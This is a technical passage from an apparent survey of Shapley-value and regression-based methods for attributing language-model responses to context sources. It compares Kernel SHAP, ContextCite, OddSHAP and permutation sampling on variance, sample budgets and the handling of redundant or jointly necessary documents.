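Goldwasser and Hooker had earlier combined an approximate model with sampling in a different way. They approximate the model near the input with a Taylor expansion, whose Shapley values they can calculate, and use the same sampled subsets to estimate Shapley values for both the model and the expansion. They know the error in the expansion's estimate, so they subtract a multiple of it from the model's estimate. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, so a correlation of 0.95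 removes about 90% of it.

Each estimate was repeated 50 times for 40 inputs from each of five datasets. For the most important features in the breast cancer data, the correction reduced the variance by 76% to 92% when the model was a neural network, but only by 14% to 22% when it was a random forest. A random forest's output changes in steps, which a smooth approximation fits poorly. The correction helped both Kernel SHAP and the sampling of single marginal contributions, so a good approximation can benefit either method.

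### Why even-order interactions cancel

Pairing each subset with its complement, or each ordering with its reverse, can also reduce the residual. Both pairings cancel the even part of v, which is the same for a subset and its complement and doesn't affect the Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues connect this cancellation to the order of the interactions.

An interaction with k members, written as before, equals +c when an even number of its members are present and −c when an odd number are. If a context keeps j of them, its complement keeps k − j. When k is even, j and k − j are both even or both odd, so the interaction has the same value in both contexts. When k is odd, one is even and the other is odd, so the value changes sign. The even part of v therefore consists of the constant and all even-order interactions, and the odd part consists of the separate effects and all odd-order interactions.

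For the regression, subtracting the two runs in a pair gives

v(S) − v(D \ S) = (sum of the scores in S) − (sum of the scores outside S) + (odd-order residual)

Even-order interactions drop out of the equations for the scores. Averaging over an ordering and its reverse also removes them, because an even-order interaction that rises by 2c when a source enters in one ordering falls by 2c in the reverse.

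Fumagalli and colleagues prove a more general result for regression. If k is odd and the sample consists of complementary pairs, a fit that includes all interactions up to order k gives the same Shapley values as one that also includes order k + 1. With 32 sources, a linear fit (k = 1) therefore gives the same Shapley values as a fit that also includes all 496 pairwise interactions.

Pairing halves the number of equations for the scores, since n runs give only n/2. In the approximate calculation, each score then has a variance of about 8σ²ₒ/n, where σ²ₒ is the residual variance from odd-order interactions. Without pairing, it would be 4(σ²ₒ + σ²ₑ)/n, where σ²ₑ is the residual variance from even-order interactions. Pairing therefore helps when even-order interactions account for more than half of the residual variance. Fumagalli and colleagues also warn that pairing isn't guaranteed to help,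 because it leaves fewer equations, but in their experiments with 10,000 runs the paired versions always did better.

By the same reasoning, reversed orders have an average variance of about 8kσ²ₒ/n. When n is much larger than 2d, the regression's variance is still lower by a factor of k, which should be at least 3 because only interactions of order 3 or higher can now cause an error. If all the remaining interactions have order 3, this advantage disappears when n falls to about 3d runs.

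*Shapley Values* (2025) compares the large-sample variances of paired Kernel SHAP and paired permutation sampling. Permutation sampling is clearly more accurate for the same number of draws, but each draw consists of an order and its reverse, which takes 2d evaluations of v. After adjusting for this, the paper recommends paired Kernel SHAP when evaluating v takes most of the computation, as it does with a language model.

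### OddSHAP

Pairing leaves interactions of order 3, 5 and so on as the source of error, and OddSHAP adds some of these to the regression. Fumagalli and colleagues designed it to choose them automatically, since 32 sources already have 4,960 possible interactions of order 3:

1. Run the model on complementary pairs of contexts.
2. Fit a set of decision trees to the results and find the largest odd-order interactions in the fitted trees.
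3. Fit a regression with one term for each source and one for each chosen interaction, using about one term per ten runs.
4. Calculate the Shapley values of the fitted regression.

If there are fewer than ten runs per source, OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees instead.

The benchmark covers eight value functions, with 30 predictions for each. DistilBERT, a small language model, judges the sentiment of film reviews, with 14 tokens as sources. ViT16 classifies images divided into 16 patches. The other six are tree-based models of tabular data. With about 100 runs per source, the mean squared error of permutation sampling, divided by that of each fitted method, was:

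| Value function | Sources | Leverage SHAP | Regression-adjusted, trees | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| Estate | 15 | 16 | 408 | 10,392 |
| ViT16 | 16 | 3.4 | 12 | 9 |
| Cancer | 30 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 26 |
| IL60, synthetic | 60 | 5 | 13 | 81 |
| CG60, synthetic | 60 | 6 | 1.8 | 23 |
| NHANES | 79 | 6 | 15 | 60 |
| Crime | 101 | 3.6 | 5 | 21 |

Leverage SHAP, which fits only the separate effects, outperforms permutation sampling by a factor of 3.4 to 16. This roughly matches the approximate calculation, and the factor does not grow with the number of sources. OddSHAP has the best average rank of the methods tested, but the regression-adjusted method with trees is more accurate on the two neural networks.

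Extra terms help only up to a point. With 10,000 model runs and about 1,000 regression terms, OddSHAP's error was lower than Leverage SHAP's by a factor of at least 6, and by a factor of 62 on the Cancer dataset. Adding many more terms made the estimates worse because the regression began to fit noise.

Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that assumes no interactions of order 5 or higher. It had the lowest error of any method on Cancer, but on DistilBERT its error was 2.6 times that of permutation sampling. They conclude that high-order interactions matter in neural networks, and a separate estimate of the interactions' sizes supports this. A fitted model can thus have higher error than sampling if it excludes interactions that v contains. The DistilBERT test used single tokens, and whole sentences or documents may interact less.

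These gains require far more runs than is practical for most users of a large language model. For ten documents, 100 runs per source is 1,000 runs, almost enough to evaluate all 1,024 subsets and calculate the Shapley values exactly. With ten documents, OddSHAP adds its first interaction only when the budget exceeds 100 runs.

### Fewer runs than sources

When there are fewer runs than sources, least squares can't determine the scores and a permutation pass can't finish. LASSO can still produce useful scores if few sources matter, because the number of runs it needs grows with the number of relevant sources times the logarithm of the total number of sources.

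Permutation sampling benefits less from sparsity. It gives an irrelevant source a score of exactly zero, but computing that score still requires adding the source to the context. If only five of 100 sentences matter, 95 of the 100 marginal contributions in each pass are zero.

The approximate calculation can be extended to this case. Suppose r of the d sources matter, and LASSO identifies them correctly and shrinks their coefficients very little. The variances of its scores then add up to about 4rσ²/n, because the other sources get zeros. For permutation sampling, the total is 4kσ²d/n, so LASSO leads by a factor of about

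k × d/r

With pairwise interactions and five relevant sources out of 100, that is a factor of 40, compared with 2 for an ordinary regression with plenty of runs. Unlike the ordinary regression's advantage, this one grows with the number of irrelevant sources. The factor of 40 is a best case, because LASSO also has to find the relevant sources. Interactions make that harder because they act as noise in a linear fit, and LASSO may give a score of zero to a source whose effect is small compared with the noise.

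Tests of another sparse method, ProxySPEX (Butler and colleagues, 2025), support the same conclusion. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the runs and keeps only the most influential effects and interactions. Witter and colleagues report that it is more accurate than Kernel SHAP up to about five runs per source, but less accurate with moderate or large budgets. Their own tree-based method does worse than Kernel SHAP with few runs, so replacing a linear model with a more flexible one isn't enough to improve accuracy at small budgets.

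## What direct comparisons have measured

Two papers compare Kernel SHAP with ContextCite on language models and reach opposite rankings. Nematov and colleagues found Kernel SHAP slightly more accurate when each answer drew on ten retrieved documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite picked out more influential sentences in much longer contexts. Only Nematov and colleagues tested sampling-based Shapley estimators, and Kernel SHAP and ContextCite both beat them at almost every budget.

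### Ten documents per question

Nematov and colleagues took 100 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, and 100 from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches. They gave the model ten documents with each question. Five could contribute to the answer, four were on the same topic but didn't help, and one was irrelevant. The answers came from three small models, which they list as Qwen-3B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.2-8B.

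For every question and model, they computed exact Shapley values from all 1,024 subsets of the documents, for a total of 614,400 ablated contexts. They then tested four approximate methods with 32, 64 or 100 runs each: Kernel SHAP, ContextCite, truncated Monte Carlo Shapley and Beta Shapley. They also used leave-one-out scores, which take 11 runs, as a baseline. All the methods used the log-probability of the original response as the value function, so this version of ContextCite was fitted to log-probabilities rather than logits.

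The first experiment measured how closely each method reproduced the ranking by exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP came first on most measures, and ContextCite was a close second. Truncated Monte Carlo was third, with Beta Shapley and leave-one-out behind it. With 100 runs, Kernel SHAP and ContextCite both reached a correlation above 0.95 with the exact values. Their Kendall's tau was above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions.

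Ten documents form 45 pairs, and a tau of 0.7 means that the two rankings agree on about 38 of them. Some disagreement is harmless, since a method that ranked everything correctly but put the five unhelpful documents in random order would have an average tau of 0.78. Nematov and colleagues define both the correlation and the tau on ranks, but the two figures are hard to reconcile that way, because a rank correlation of 0.95 usually goes with a tau of about 0.8. The 0.95 may instead be a correlation between the scores themselves, where a few influential documents dominate.

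ContextCite came close to the exact Shapley values here even though its coefficients approach Banzhaf values, which can differ from Shapley values when three or more sources interact. If such interactions had been strong, it could not have come this close, however many runs it used.

Most methods found the most important document about 80% of the time or more. For a user who only wants to know which document mattered most, the methods therefore differ less than they do in ranking all the documents.

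### Finding the documents that matter together

The second experiment did not treat Shapley values as the right answer. For each k from 2 to 5, Nematov and colleagues searched for the k documents whose joint removal lowered the response's log-probability most. They then measured precision, the share of those documents that appeared in each method's top k. The table gives the average precision over the three models and four values of k, calculated from their results:

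| Method | Natural Questions: 32, 64, 100 runs | BioASQ: 32, 64, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 71%, 75%, 75% | 76%, 79%, 80% |
| ContextCite | 69%, 74%, 76% | 74%, 78%, 79% |
| Truncated Monte Carlo | 65%, 69%, 71% | 70%, 74%, 76% |
| Beta Shapley | 59%, 61%, 61% | 67%, 67%, 66% |
| Leave-one-out (11 runs) | 57% | 69% |
| Exact Shapley (1,024 runs) | 76% | 80% |

Random guessing would average 35%. On both datasets, Kernel SHAP with 32 runs was about as precise as truncated Monte Carlo with 100, and ContextCite with 32 runs matched truncated Monte Carlo with 64. Fitting a model thus reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of two to three. This is consistent with the approximate variance calculation for ten sources, which gives a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 depending on the budget and the order of the interactions.

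The gap in precision between Kernel SHAP and truncated Monte Carlo on the same budget is modest, at four to six percentage points, but consistent. Across two datasets, three models, three budgets and four values of k, Kernel SHAP was more precise in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. ContextCite was more precise than truncated Monte Carlo in 66, tied in one and less precise in five, by at most two points. Four of those five were on Natural Questions.

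Kernel SHAP's lead over ContextCite is much less consistent. It did better in 41 of the 72 comparisons and worse in 15, with 16 ties. But on Natural Questions with 100 runs, ContextCite did better in seven of the 12 comparisons and worse in three.

Averages also hide differences between models. These are the precisions on Natural Questions with 100 runs for the approximate methods:

| Method | Qwen, k = 2 | Qwen, k = 5 | Mistral, k = 2 | Mistral, k = 5 | Llama, k = 2 | Llama, k = 5 |
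|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 73% | 74% | 80% | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Kernel SHAP | 75% | 75% | 79% | 76% | 79% | 75% |
| ContextCite | 75% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 82% | 73% |
| Truncated Monte Carlo | 68% | 70% | 76% | 73% | 72% | 75% |
| Leave-one-out | 61% | 60% | 57% | 61% | 62% | 59% |

With Llama, ContextCite scores ten points higher than truncated Monte Carlo when the task is to find two documents (k = 2), but two points lower when it is to find five (k = 5). For most methods, precision barely changes between k = 2 and k = 5, although random guessing would rise from 20% to 50%, so these methods do worse relative to chance when there are more documents to find.

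Leave-one-out does poorly on Natural Questions but not on BioASQ. With Llama on BioASQ, it found 76% of the most damaging pair of documents using 11 runs, while truncated Monte Carlo found 69% with 32 runs, 69% with 64 and 72% with 100. A user who needs only the top two documents might therefore gain nothing from a small sample of random orders.

### How an approximation can beat the exact values

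ContextCite with 100 runs was more precise than exact Shapley values in six of 24 comparisons, including one on Llama, where it scored 82% against 79%. This can happen because Shapley values average a document's effect over contexts of every size, whereas the search for the most damaging group removes k documents from the full context.

Banzhaf values can do better than Shapley values when several documents repeat the same fact. Suppose, as an invented example, that three documents contain the same fact, and the log-probability rises by 6 if at least one of them is present. Two other documents, Z and W, independently add 1.8 and 1.7. Each copy has a Shapley value of 2, so removing the two documents with the highest Shapley values removes two copies, which changes nothing because the third remains. Z and W have the highest Banzhaf values, because each copy's is only 1.5, and removing them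 lowers the log-probability by 3.5, the largest drop that removing any two documents can cause.

Several of the five relevant documents may well have repeated the same answer, but chance could also explain Llama's three-point difference, which is six documents out of 200 (two for each of 100 questions). Nematov and colleagues give no margins of error for these precisions. When k is 2, each question scores 0, ½ or 1, so a precision of 75% over 100 questions has a standard error between 2.5 and 4.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two methods is probably smaller, because both used the same questions, but it could still be as large as the difference.

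The same doubt applies to any single comparison between Kernel SHAP and truncated Monte Carlo. Winning 71 of 72 comparisons is harder to dismiss, even though the comparisons overlap heavily. The same questions appear at every budget, and a document in the most damaging pair is often also in the most damaging group of five.

### How strong the sampling baselines were

Ten documents have only 1,024 subsets, so a user who stored every result would never need more than 1,024 runs. Nematov and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that, for high accuracy, the two sampling methods need a number of runs proportional to d!, the number of possible orders (3,628,800 for ten documents). In the workshop slides *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues say only that the sampling methods need more samples, which the results support.

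The paper describes the budget as the number of values of v that a method may compute. On that reading, 32 runs are enough for three complete random orders of ten documents, and 100 runs are enough for ten. The paper doesn't explain how an unfinished order or a repeated subset counts toward the budget. Repeated subsets make only a small difference, since about ten of the 92 runs in ten random orders would be repeats, and storing results would free enough runs for roughly one more order.

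Counting the budget differently could change the comparison more. If the budget was counted in whole orders, truncated Monte Carlo would have had up to 290 runs at the lowest setting, and its real disadvantage would be much larger than the table shows. If every marginal contribution required two new runs, as it does when a program scores the documents separately, 32 runs would produce only 16 measurements instead of 30, and part of the deficit would come from an inefficient program rather than from sampling orders.

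It is also unclear how much truncation contributed to Truncated Monte Carlo's error, because the paper gives no tolerance for stopping an order early. Precision was still rising between 64 and 100 runs, so sampling noise probably caused at least part of the remaining error.

Nematov and colleagues don't mention pairing each order with its reverse, which is a more serious omission. With ten documents, one such pair takes 20 runs and gives exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two documents, so a sampler with reversed orders could have done very well even at the lowest budget. Interactions among three or more documents would make the estimates less accurate, but ContextCite came close to the exact Shapley values, which suggests that these interactions weren't dominant.

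Pairing could also have given Kernel SHAP an advantage unrelated to regression. The shap package runs most subsets together with their complements, but Nematov and colleagues don't identify the implementation they used. ContextCite's standard procedure draws every context independently, so if they followed it, ContextCite's lead over truncated Monte Carlo can't come from pairing. Neither fitted method has been tested against random orders that are also paired.

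Beta Shapley's poor results are weak evidence about sampling in general. It estimates an average with different weights from the Shapley value's, although Nematov and colleagues present it as a more efficient way to estimate Shapley values. Its precision hardly changed between 32 and 100 runs, and on BioASQ it fell slightly. An estimator converging on a different target would behave this way, because more runs would reduce its noise but not the gap between its target and the Shapley values. The paper doesn't report the two parameters that set the weights, so the exact target is unknown.

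The experiment is good evidence that a linear fit beats a basic version of permutation sampling with ten documents and up to 100 runs, but weaker evidence that it beats sampling methods in general. A linear fit also beat permutation sampling on DistilBERT in the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues, but with about ten times as many runs per source as the maximum in this experiment.

### ContextCite against the shap package

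Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with the shap package's implementation of Kernel SHAP in an appendix, measuring the top-k log-probability drop. Both estimators fit a linear model with a LASSO penalty, but they weight the subsets differently.

ContextCite consistently found more influential sentences, and its advantage was largest with few ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the set-up of their extended evaluation, which has up to 1,000 examples per dataset instead of 100. They plot the results with 95% confidence intervals, so this comparison is statistically better documented than that of Nematov and colleagues.

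Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that ContextCite gives a more faithful surrogate model, but the top-k drop doesn't measure that directly. It depends only on which k sentences rank highest, so a surrogate could rank the right sentences highest and still predict badly what happens when half of the context is missing. The linear datamodeling score measures such predictions, but the researchers don't report it for this comparison. They also don't compare either method with exact Shapley values, which would be impossible to compute for contexts of this length.

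The result is also limited to one implementation. The paper doesn't give the penalty that the package used, though a penalty can change which sentences get a score when there are fewer runs than sentences. The test didn't include Olsen and Jullum's corrected weights or Musco and Witter's leverage-score sampling, both of which came out at about the same time or later.

### Ten documents or a hundred sentences

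The most obvious difference between the two tests is the number of sources. Nematov and colleagues always had more runs than documents, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues often had fewer runs than sentences:

| Dataset | Average sources | Runs per source, smallest budget (32) | Runs per source, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematov and colleagues, both datasets | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| CNN DailyMail | 32 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
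| MS MARCO | 36 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Hotpot QA | 42 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Natural Questions, whole articles | 103 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| TyDi QA | 166 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The last five rows describe the datasets in the ContextCite paper, where the largest budget is 256 ablations. The averages understate the range, since one TyDi QA article has 872 sentences. In the news and Hotpot QA contexts, ContextCite needs about 256 ablations to match the runs per source in Nematov and colleagues' middle budget. The two papers therefore cover largely separate conditions, and both results could be right.

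Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's advantage was greatest at small budgets, which fits this account. Sparsity also fits it, because it lets LASSO use fewer runs on long articles. Nematov and colleagues chose five of every ten documents for their potential to contribute to the answer, which leaves LASSO few coefficients to set to zero.

### How the sampling designs differ on long contexts

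Kernel SHAP's choice of subsets could be a disadvantage when the context is long and the budget is small. To learn which of two sentences influenced the response, a regression needs contexts that keep one and remove the other, because contexts that keep or remove both can't separate their effects.

Under ContextCite's coin tosses, half of all contexts separate any two given sentences. Kernel SHAP draws many contexts that are almost empty or almost complete, and these separate few pairs. Among subsets of size s, the share that separates two given sources is

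2s(d − s) / [d(d − 1)]

and Kernel SHAP draws size s with a probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)). The two factors of s(d − s) cancel. Summing over all sizes gives the chance that one sampled context separates the two sources:

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(d − 1))

This is 35% for ten sources but only 19% for 100. When subsets are paired with their complements, 32 runs give only 16 independent chances to tell two sentences apart, because a subset and its complement separate the same sources. Some irrelevant sentences may then appear in exactly the same runs as the sentence that mattered, and no regression can distinguish them from it.

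The expected number of such sentences is d − 1 times the chance that all the pairs of runs fail to separate two given sources:

| Sources | Share of contexts that separate two sources, Kernel SHAP | Expected indistinguishable sources, 32 paired runs | Expected indistinguishable sources, 64 paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 32 | 25% | 0.3 | below 0.01 |
| 100 | 19% | 3.2 | 0.1 |
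| 166 | 18% | 7.5 | 0.3 |

For an article of 100 sentences, Kernel SHAP with 32 paired runs would on average be unable to distinguish three irrelevant sentences from the relevant one. With ContextCite's 32 independent draws, the expected number is practically zero even for 166 sentences. Kernel SHAP's problem also nearly disappears with ten documents or a larger budget. This pattern matches the results in both papers. Kernel SHAP does well with ten documents, and ContextCite's lead on longer contexts is greatest with few ablations.

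The calculation shows that the sampling design could have produced the observed reversal, but not that it did. Neither paper includes a direct test, which would fit the same penalized regression to both kinds of sample while varying only the number of sources. Changing the sampling probabilities while correcting the weights, as Leverage SHAP does, would also show whether the problem comes from the choice of subsets or from the Shapley kernel's weights.

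### Different measures of success

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Nematov and colleagues' first experiment scores methods by their closeness to Shapley values, which gives Kernel SHAP some advantage because it estimates those values and ContextCite doesn't. This measure is suitable for dividing credit, as in *MaxShapley* (2025), which seeks fair attribution to the sources behind generated search answers. It is less suitable for finding the passage that misled a model, because the right passage needs to rank near the top but the size of its score may not matter.

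The second experiment, which doesn't have this built-in advantage, measures the effect of removing the highest-ranked sources together, as the top-k drop does. Kernel SHAP still beat ContextCite on average with 32 and 64 runs, so switching from Shapley values to joint removal is not enough on its own to put ContextCite ahead.

The two removal measures still differ, because precision treats every missed document alike, whereas the top-k drop depends on how much the removed sources mattered. Suppose removing the most damaging pair of documents lowers the log-probability by 10, and removing another pair that shares one document with the first lowers it by 9.9. A method that picks the second pair has a precision of 50%, but its top-2 drop is 99% of the maximum. A method that finds one crucial document and misses another could have the same precision and a much smaller drop. Nematov and colleagues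 report only precision, so we can't tell from their results which case was more common.

Nematov and colleagues remove whole documents, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove sentences, which are more likely to depend on the wording of their neighbours. Interactions between sentences may therefore differ from those between documents, but neither group measured both in the same context.

### Choosing contexts as the results come in

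In all these methods, the user can choose the contexts before seeing any results, apart from deciding when to stop a truncated pass. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses earlier results to choose the next context. It treats attribution as a bandit problem, which involves repeatedly choosing between options with unknown rewards and balancing trying new options against reusing those that have worked. Here, the options are subsets of the context, and a subset has a high reward if it makes the original response probable.

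Their method uses Linear Thompson Sampling, which in general works as follows:

1. Keep a linear model of how much each part of the context contributes, along with the uncertainty about each coefficient.
2. Draw one plausible set of coefficients at random from the model.
3. Choose the subset that would do best if those coefficients were right, and run the language model on it.
4. Update the linear model with the result, and repeat.

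The chosen subsets often include parts that may be important and less often include parts that have repeatedly shown no effect. Pan and colleagues report up to 30% fewer model queries than existing approaches on several question-answering benchmarks, with attributions that were as good or better. A 30% reduction would take a method from 32 runs to about 22, though the typical reduction may be smaller.

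They contrast their method with SHAP and other approaches that sample subsets uniformly, though of the two methods covered here, only ContextCite does so, not Kernel SHAP. The result suggests that a linear fit can use its runs more efficiently if they are chosen one after another. It doesn't show whether fitting beats averaging, because the bandit method also fits a linear model.

Thompson Sampling in its basic form needs each result before it can choose the next subset, so with enough hardware to run 32 contexts in parallel, ContextCite could finish sooner even if it uses more computation. The bandit method suits users who pay for each query and can wait for the answer.

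Randl and colleagues developed PMCSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by Monte Carlo sampling, to measure which retrieved documents a model draws on when it writes an answer. They compared these scores with the search component's ranking of the documents and found serious mismatches on two datasets, TREC CAsT and FoodSafeSum. This comparison tests how well the two parts of a RAG system work together. It doesn't establish how many runs PMCSHAP would need to match the accuracy of a fitted model.

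## When sources repeat or depend on one another

A linear surrogate gives each source a single effect, whatever else the context contains, but a retrieved document's effect often depends on the other documents. Three news reports may repeat the same fact, so removing one changes nothing, or an answer may need one fact from each of two documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that a linear fit fails when many sources contain the same information, because the response then changes only if all of them are missing. They don't test this, but a small game shows how it would happen.

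### Several copies of one fact

Suppose m sources contain the same fact and any one of them is enough. Let v be 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise, where the unit could stand for a rise of 10 in the logit. No other source has any effect. The three kinds of score treat the copies very differently:

- The Shapley value of each copy is 1/m, because only the first copy to enter changes v, and each is equally likely to be first.
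- The Banzhaf value of each copy is 1/2^(m−1), the chance that a random subset contains none of the other copies.
- The leave-one-out score of each copy is 0 if there are at least two, because the others still supply the fact.

Under uniform sampling, the best linear fit explains a share m / (2^m − 1) of the variance in v. This is because v is a constant plus one interaction term for each group of copies, where each term switches sign whenever a member of its group enters or leaves. These 2^m − 1 terms are all the same size, and a linear model can represent only the m terms that involve a single copy. A model that adds pairs explains more of the variance, but its share also shrinks as the number of copies grows.

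| Copies | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Variance explained, linear fit | Variance explained, with pairs | Chance that none of 32 uniform ablations removes every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | below 0.01% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 67% | 100% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 43% | 86% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 1% | 5% | 97% |

The last column matters most for ContextCite. With five copies, an ablation that removes each source with probability 1/2 removes all five once in 32 runs on average. In a set of 32 runs, there is a 36% chance that none removes all five. The response is then equally probable in every run, and LASSO gives every source a score of zero, even though the fact came entirely from the context. There is a 37% chance that exactly one run removes all five. In a context of 32 sentences, that run also removes about 13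 or 14 irrelevant sentences, and the data don't show whether removing those or the copies made the response less probable. With 256 runs, the chance that none removes every copy falls to 0.03% for five copies but is still 78% for ten.

Kernel SHAP avoids this failure. Its fit must match v for the empty and full contexts, so the scores always add up to 1 and can't all be zero. This constraint alone doesn't determine which sources should get the credit, but Kernel SHAP also draws many nearly empty contexts. With 32 sentences, about 24% of its draws omit all five copies, compared with 3% of ContextCite's. Drawing so many nearly empty or nearly full contexts makes it harder to tell two sources apart in a long context, but helps detect repetition.

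Permutation sampling also distributes the total, because every full pass starts with the empty context and ends with the full one. The first copy to enter gets a score of 1 for that pass, and every other source gets 0. Irrelevant sources therefore never get credit, but the division among the copies is noisy. With ten documents, 32 runs allow three full passes, which can credit at most three of the five copies. Any given copy has a 51% chance of scoring zero, although its Shapley value is 1/5.

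### Sources that work only together

If the response instead needs all m sources, v is 1 when they are all present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each source the full effect of 1, so the scores add up to m. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are 1/m and 1/2^(m−1), the same as for the copies.

The two games have the same scores because Shapley values depend only on the difference between v for a set and v for its complement. Keeping a set S in one game has the same effect as removing S in the other, so that difference is identical in both. The linear fit also explains the same share of the variance, and ContextCite runs the same risk of giving every source a score of zero. This happens when no run keeps all five necessary sources, and the chance of that is 36% with 32 ablations.

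Two documents are enough to show what the scores hide. In each row of this table, the pair together raises v by 1:

| Relation between the two documents | Shapley value of each | Effect of adding one to an empty context | Leave-one-out score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each supplies half of the answer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The response needs both | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

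The Banzhaf values are also 1/2 in every row. A user who sees two equal scores can't tell whether one document would have been enough. To find out, the user can run the model two more times per document, once with only that document and once with everything except it.

### Three scenarios with invented facts

Nematov and colleagues built a synthetic dataset around these three relations, which they call redundancy, complementarity and synergy, with 20 questions for each. The questions concern fictional places and people, so the model can't answer from memory. Language models wrote the questions and documents, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each question came with two useful documents, A and B, in the first two positions, followed by eight that didn't help. The researchers asked each question twice, the second time with A and B swapped, and applied all their attribution methods,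 including exact Shapley values, to both answers. They report the results mainly as charts and examples, not as error rates.

In the redundancy scenario, whichever of the two duplicate documents came first consistently scored higher, both before and after the swap. Nematov and colleagues call this position bias, but their published example suggests a simpler cause. Both documents describe the traditional greeting of a place called Blimpton, one as "touching elbows" and the other as an "elbow-touch greeting". Mistral-7B's answer used the wording of whichever document came first. The value function measures the probability of the exact response, so the document that supplied the wording should score higher, even though both contain the same fact.

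The model wrote a new response after each swap, so the experiment can't show whether position affected the scores directly or by changing the response's wording. Scoring the first response under both document orders would separate the two effects.

In the complementarity scenario, all the methods identified both useful documents, as did an exhaustive search. The first document again scored slightly higher than the second. Nematov and colleagues conclude that one can't tell complementary documents from duplicates by their scores, as expected from the table of two-document games. Their example is weak, however. The question was which two functions a magical loom performs, and Mistral-7B answered only that the loom "performs two functions". Because this answer mostly repeats the question, its probability reveals little about whether the model used the documents.

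### Why the first step scores low

The synergy scenario produced the clearest result. One question asks for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. Document A identifies the actor as Lyra Vael, and document B gives her salary. All the methods scored B much higher than A, and swapping the documents made no difference. The average scores over all the questions showed the same gap for Qwen, Mistral and Llama.

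Nematov and colleagues define synergy as a case in which neither document is useful alone. If that were true of the value function, the two documents' exact Shapley values would be equal, because the symmetry axiom gives equal scores to sources with the same marginal contributions. The gap between them therefore shows that B was useful alone. Document B names Lyra Vael, gives her salary and describes her as one of the highest earners, so a model that sees only B can guess that she is the actor in question.

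Another of their examples lets us estimate the size of the effect. The question asks about the weather in the capital of Suvsambil. One document says that the capital is Savrak, another that Savrak is sunny, and a third that a different town is cloudy. Without the document about the capital, a model can still pick one of the two towns and be right half the time. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the answer "sunny" has these values while the document about the other town stays in place:

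| Documents kept | Probability of "sunny" | v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| Capital only | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| Weather in Savrak only | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 | −0.11 |

The exact Shapley values are 0.35 for the document about the capital and 3.46 for the one about the weather. The capital document gets a low value, even though a person would say that the answer requires both, because the value function measures only the change in the answer's log-probability. Adding that document turns a lucky guess into a certain answer, which doubles the probability but adds only 0.69 to its logarithm.

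The gap can narrow when the response states the intermediate facts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a Hotpot QA question about which artist worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Llama-3-8B's response named Steven Wilson and stated both facts about him. ContextCite gave 1.82 to the sentence that introduces his album, 1.79 to the one with its release date, and 1.46 to the one that mentions King Crimson. Because the response states each fact, each supporting sentence makes some of the response's words more probable. This is a single example, but it suggests that a user who wants the intermediate steps to score well would do better to attribute a response that states them.

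### What more runs can fix

Exact Shapley values have no sampling error, so including them in this experiment separates errors due to sampling from defects in the Shapley values themselves. An estimator that converges on the exact values can't remove a defect they share. Three of the defects here are of this kind: the low score for the first step, the higher score for the copy whose wording the model followed, and the identical scores for duplicates and jointly necessary sources.

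More runs fix the failures caused by too few samples. With enough ablations, ContextCite will include some that remove all five copies, and with enough random orders, permutation sampling will divide the credit evenly. The low Banzhaf values, however, follow from how the Banzhaf value is defined, not from sampling error or a defect of Shapley values. As the number of runs grows, ContextCite's scores for the five copies approach 1/16 each, apart from the effect of the penalty. A user who wants the scores to add up to the total effect has to choose a different target.

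### Sentences that depend on their neighbours

Deleting a sentence can change whom a pronoun in the next one refers to, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example about John, Charlie and San Francisco. Removing the sentence about John from the full context does not affect the probability of the response "Charlie sometimes visits San Francisco". But when the ablation removes the sentence about Charlie and keeps the ones about John and San Francisco, John becomes the visitor, and the name "Charlie" becomes less probable. If the sentence about John lowers v by 1 in this case and has no effect otherwise, its leave-one-out score is 0, but its Shapley value is −1/6 and its Banzhaf value is −1/4. Both negative scores come from ablated contexts in which John is the visitor, a claim absent from the original.

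More runs would only estimate these scores more precisely. It is better to change the sources, for example by scoring whole paragraphs, so that a pronoun and the name it refers to are kept or removed together. On Hotpot QA, whose contexts consist of several short documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep a document's title whenever at least one of its sentences remains. The sentence "He has also worked with artists such as Opeth, King Crimson" would then always appear with its document's title, which can make clear who "he" is.

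Smaller sources make the problem worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that words may depend on each other much more than sentences do, which would help explain why their word-level scores have a lower LDS on DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning over a paragraph.

Dependence within the response causes a separate problem. In the earlier example of a birth year followed by an age, every source gets a near-zero score for the age. These scores correctly measure how much the context affects the age once the response has stated the year, but the user may conclude that the model invented the age.

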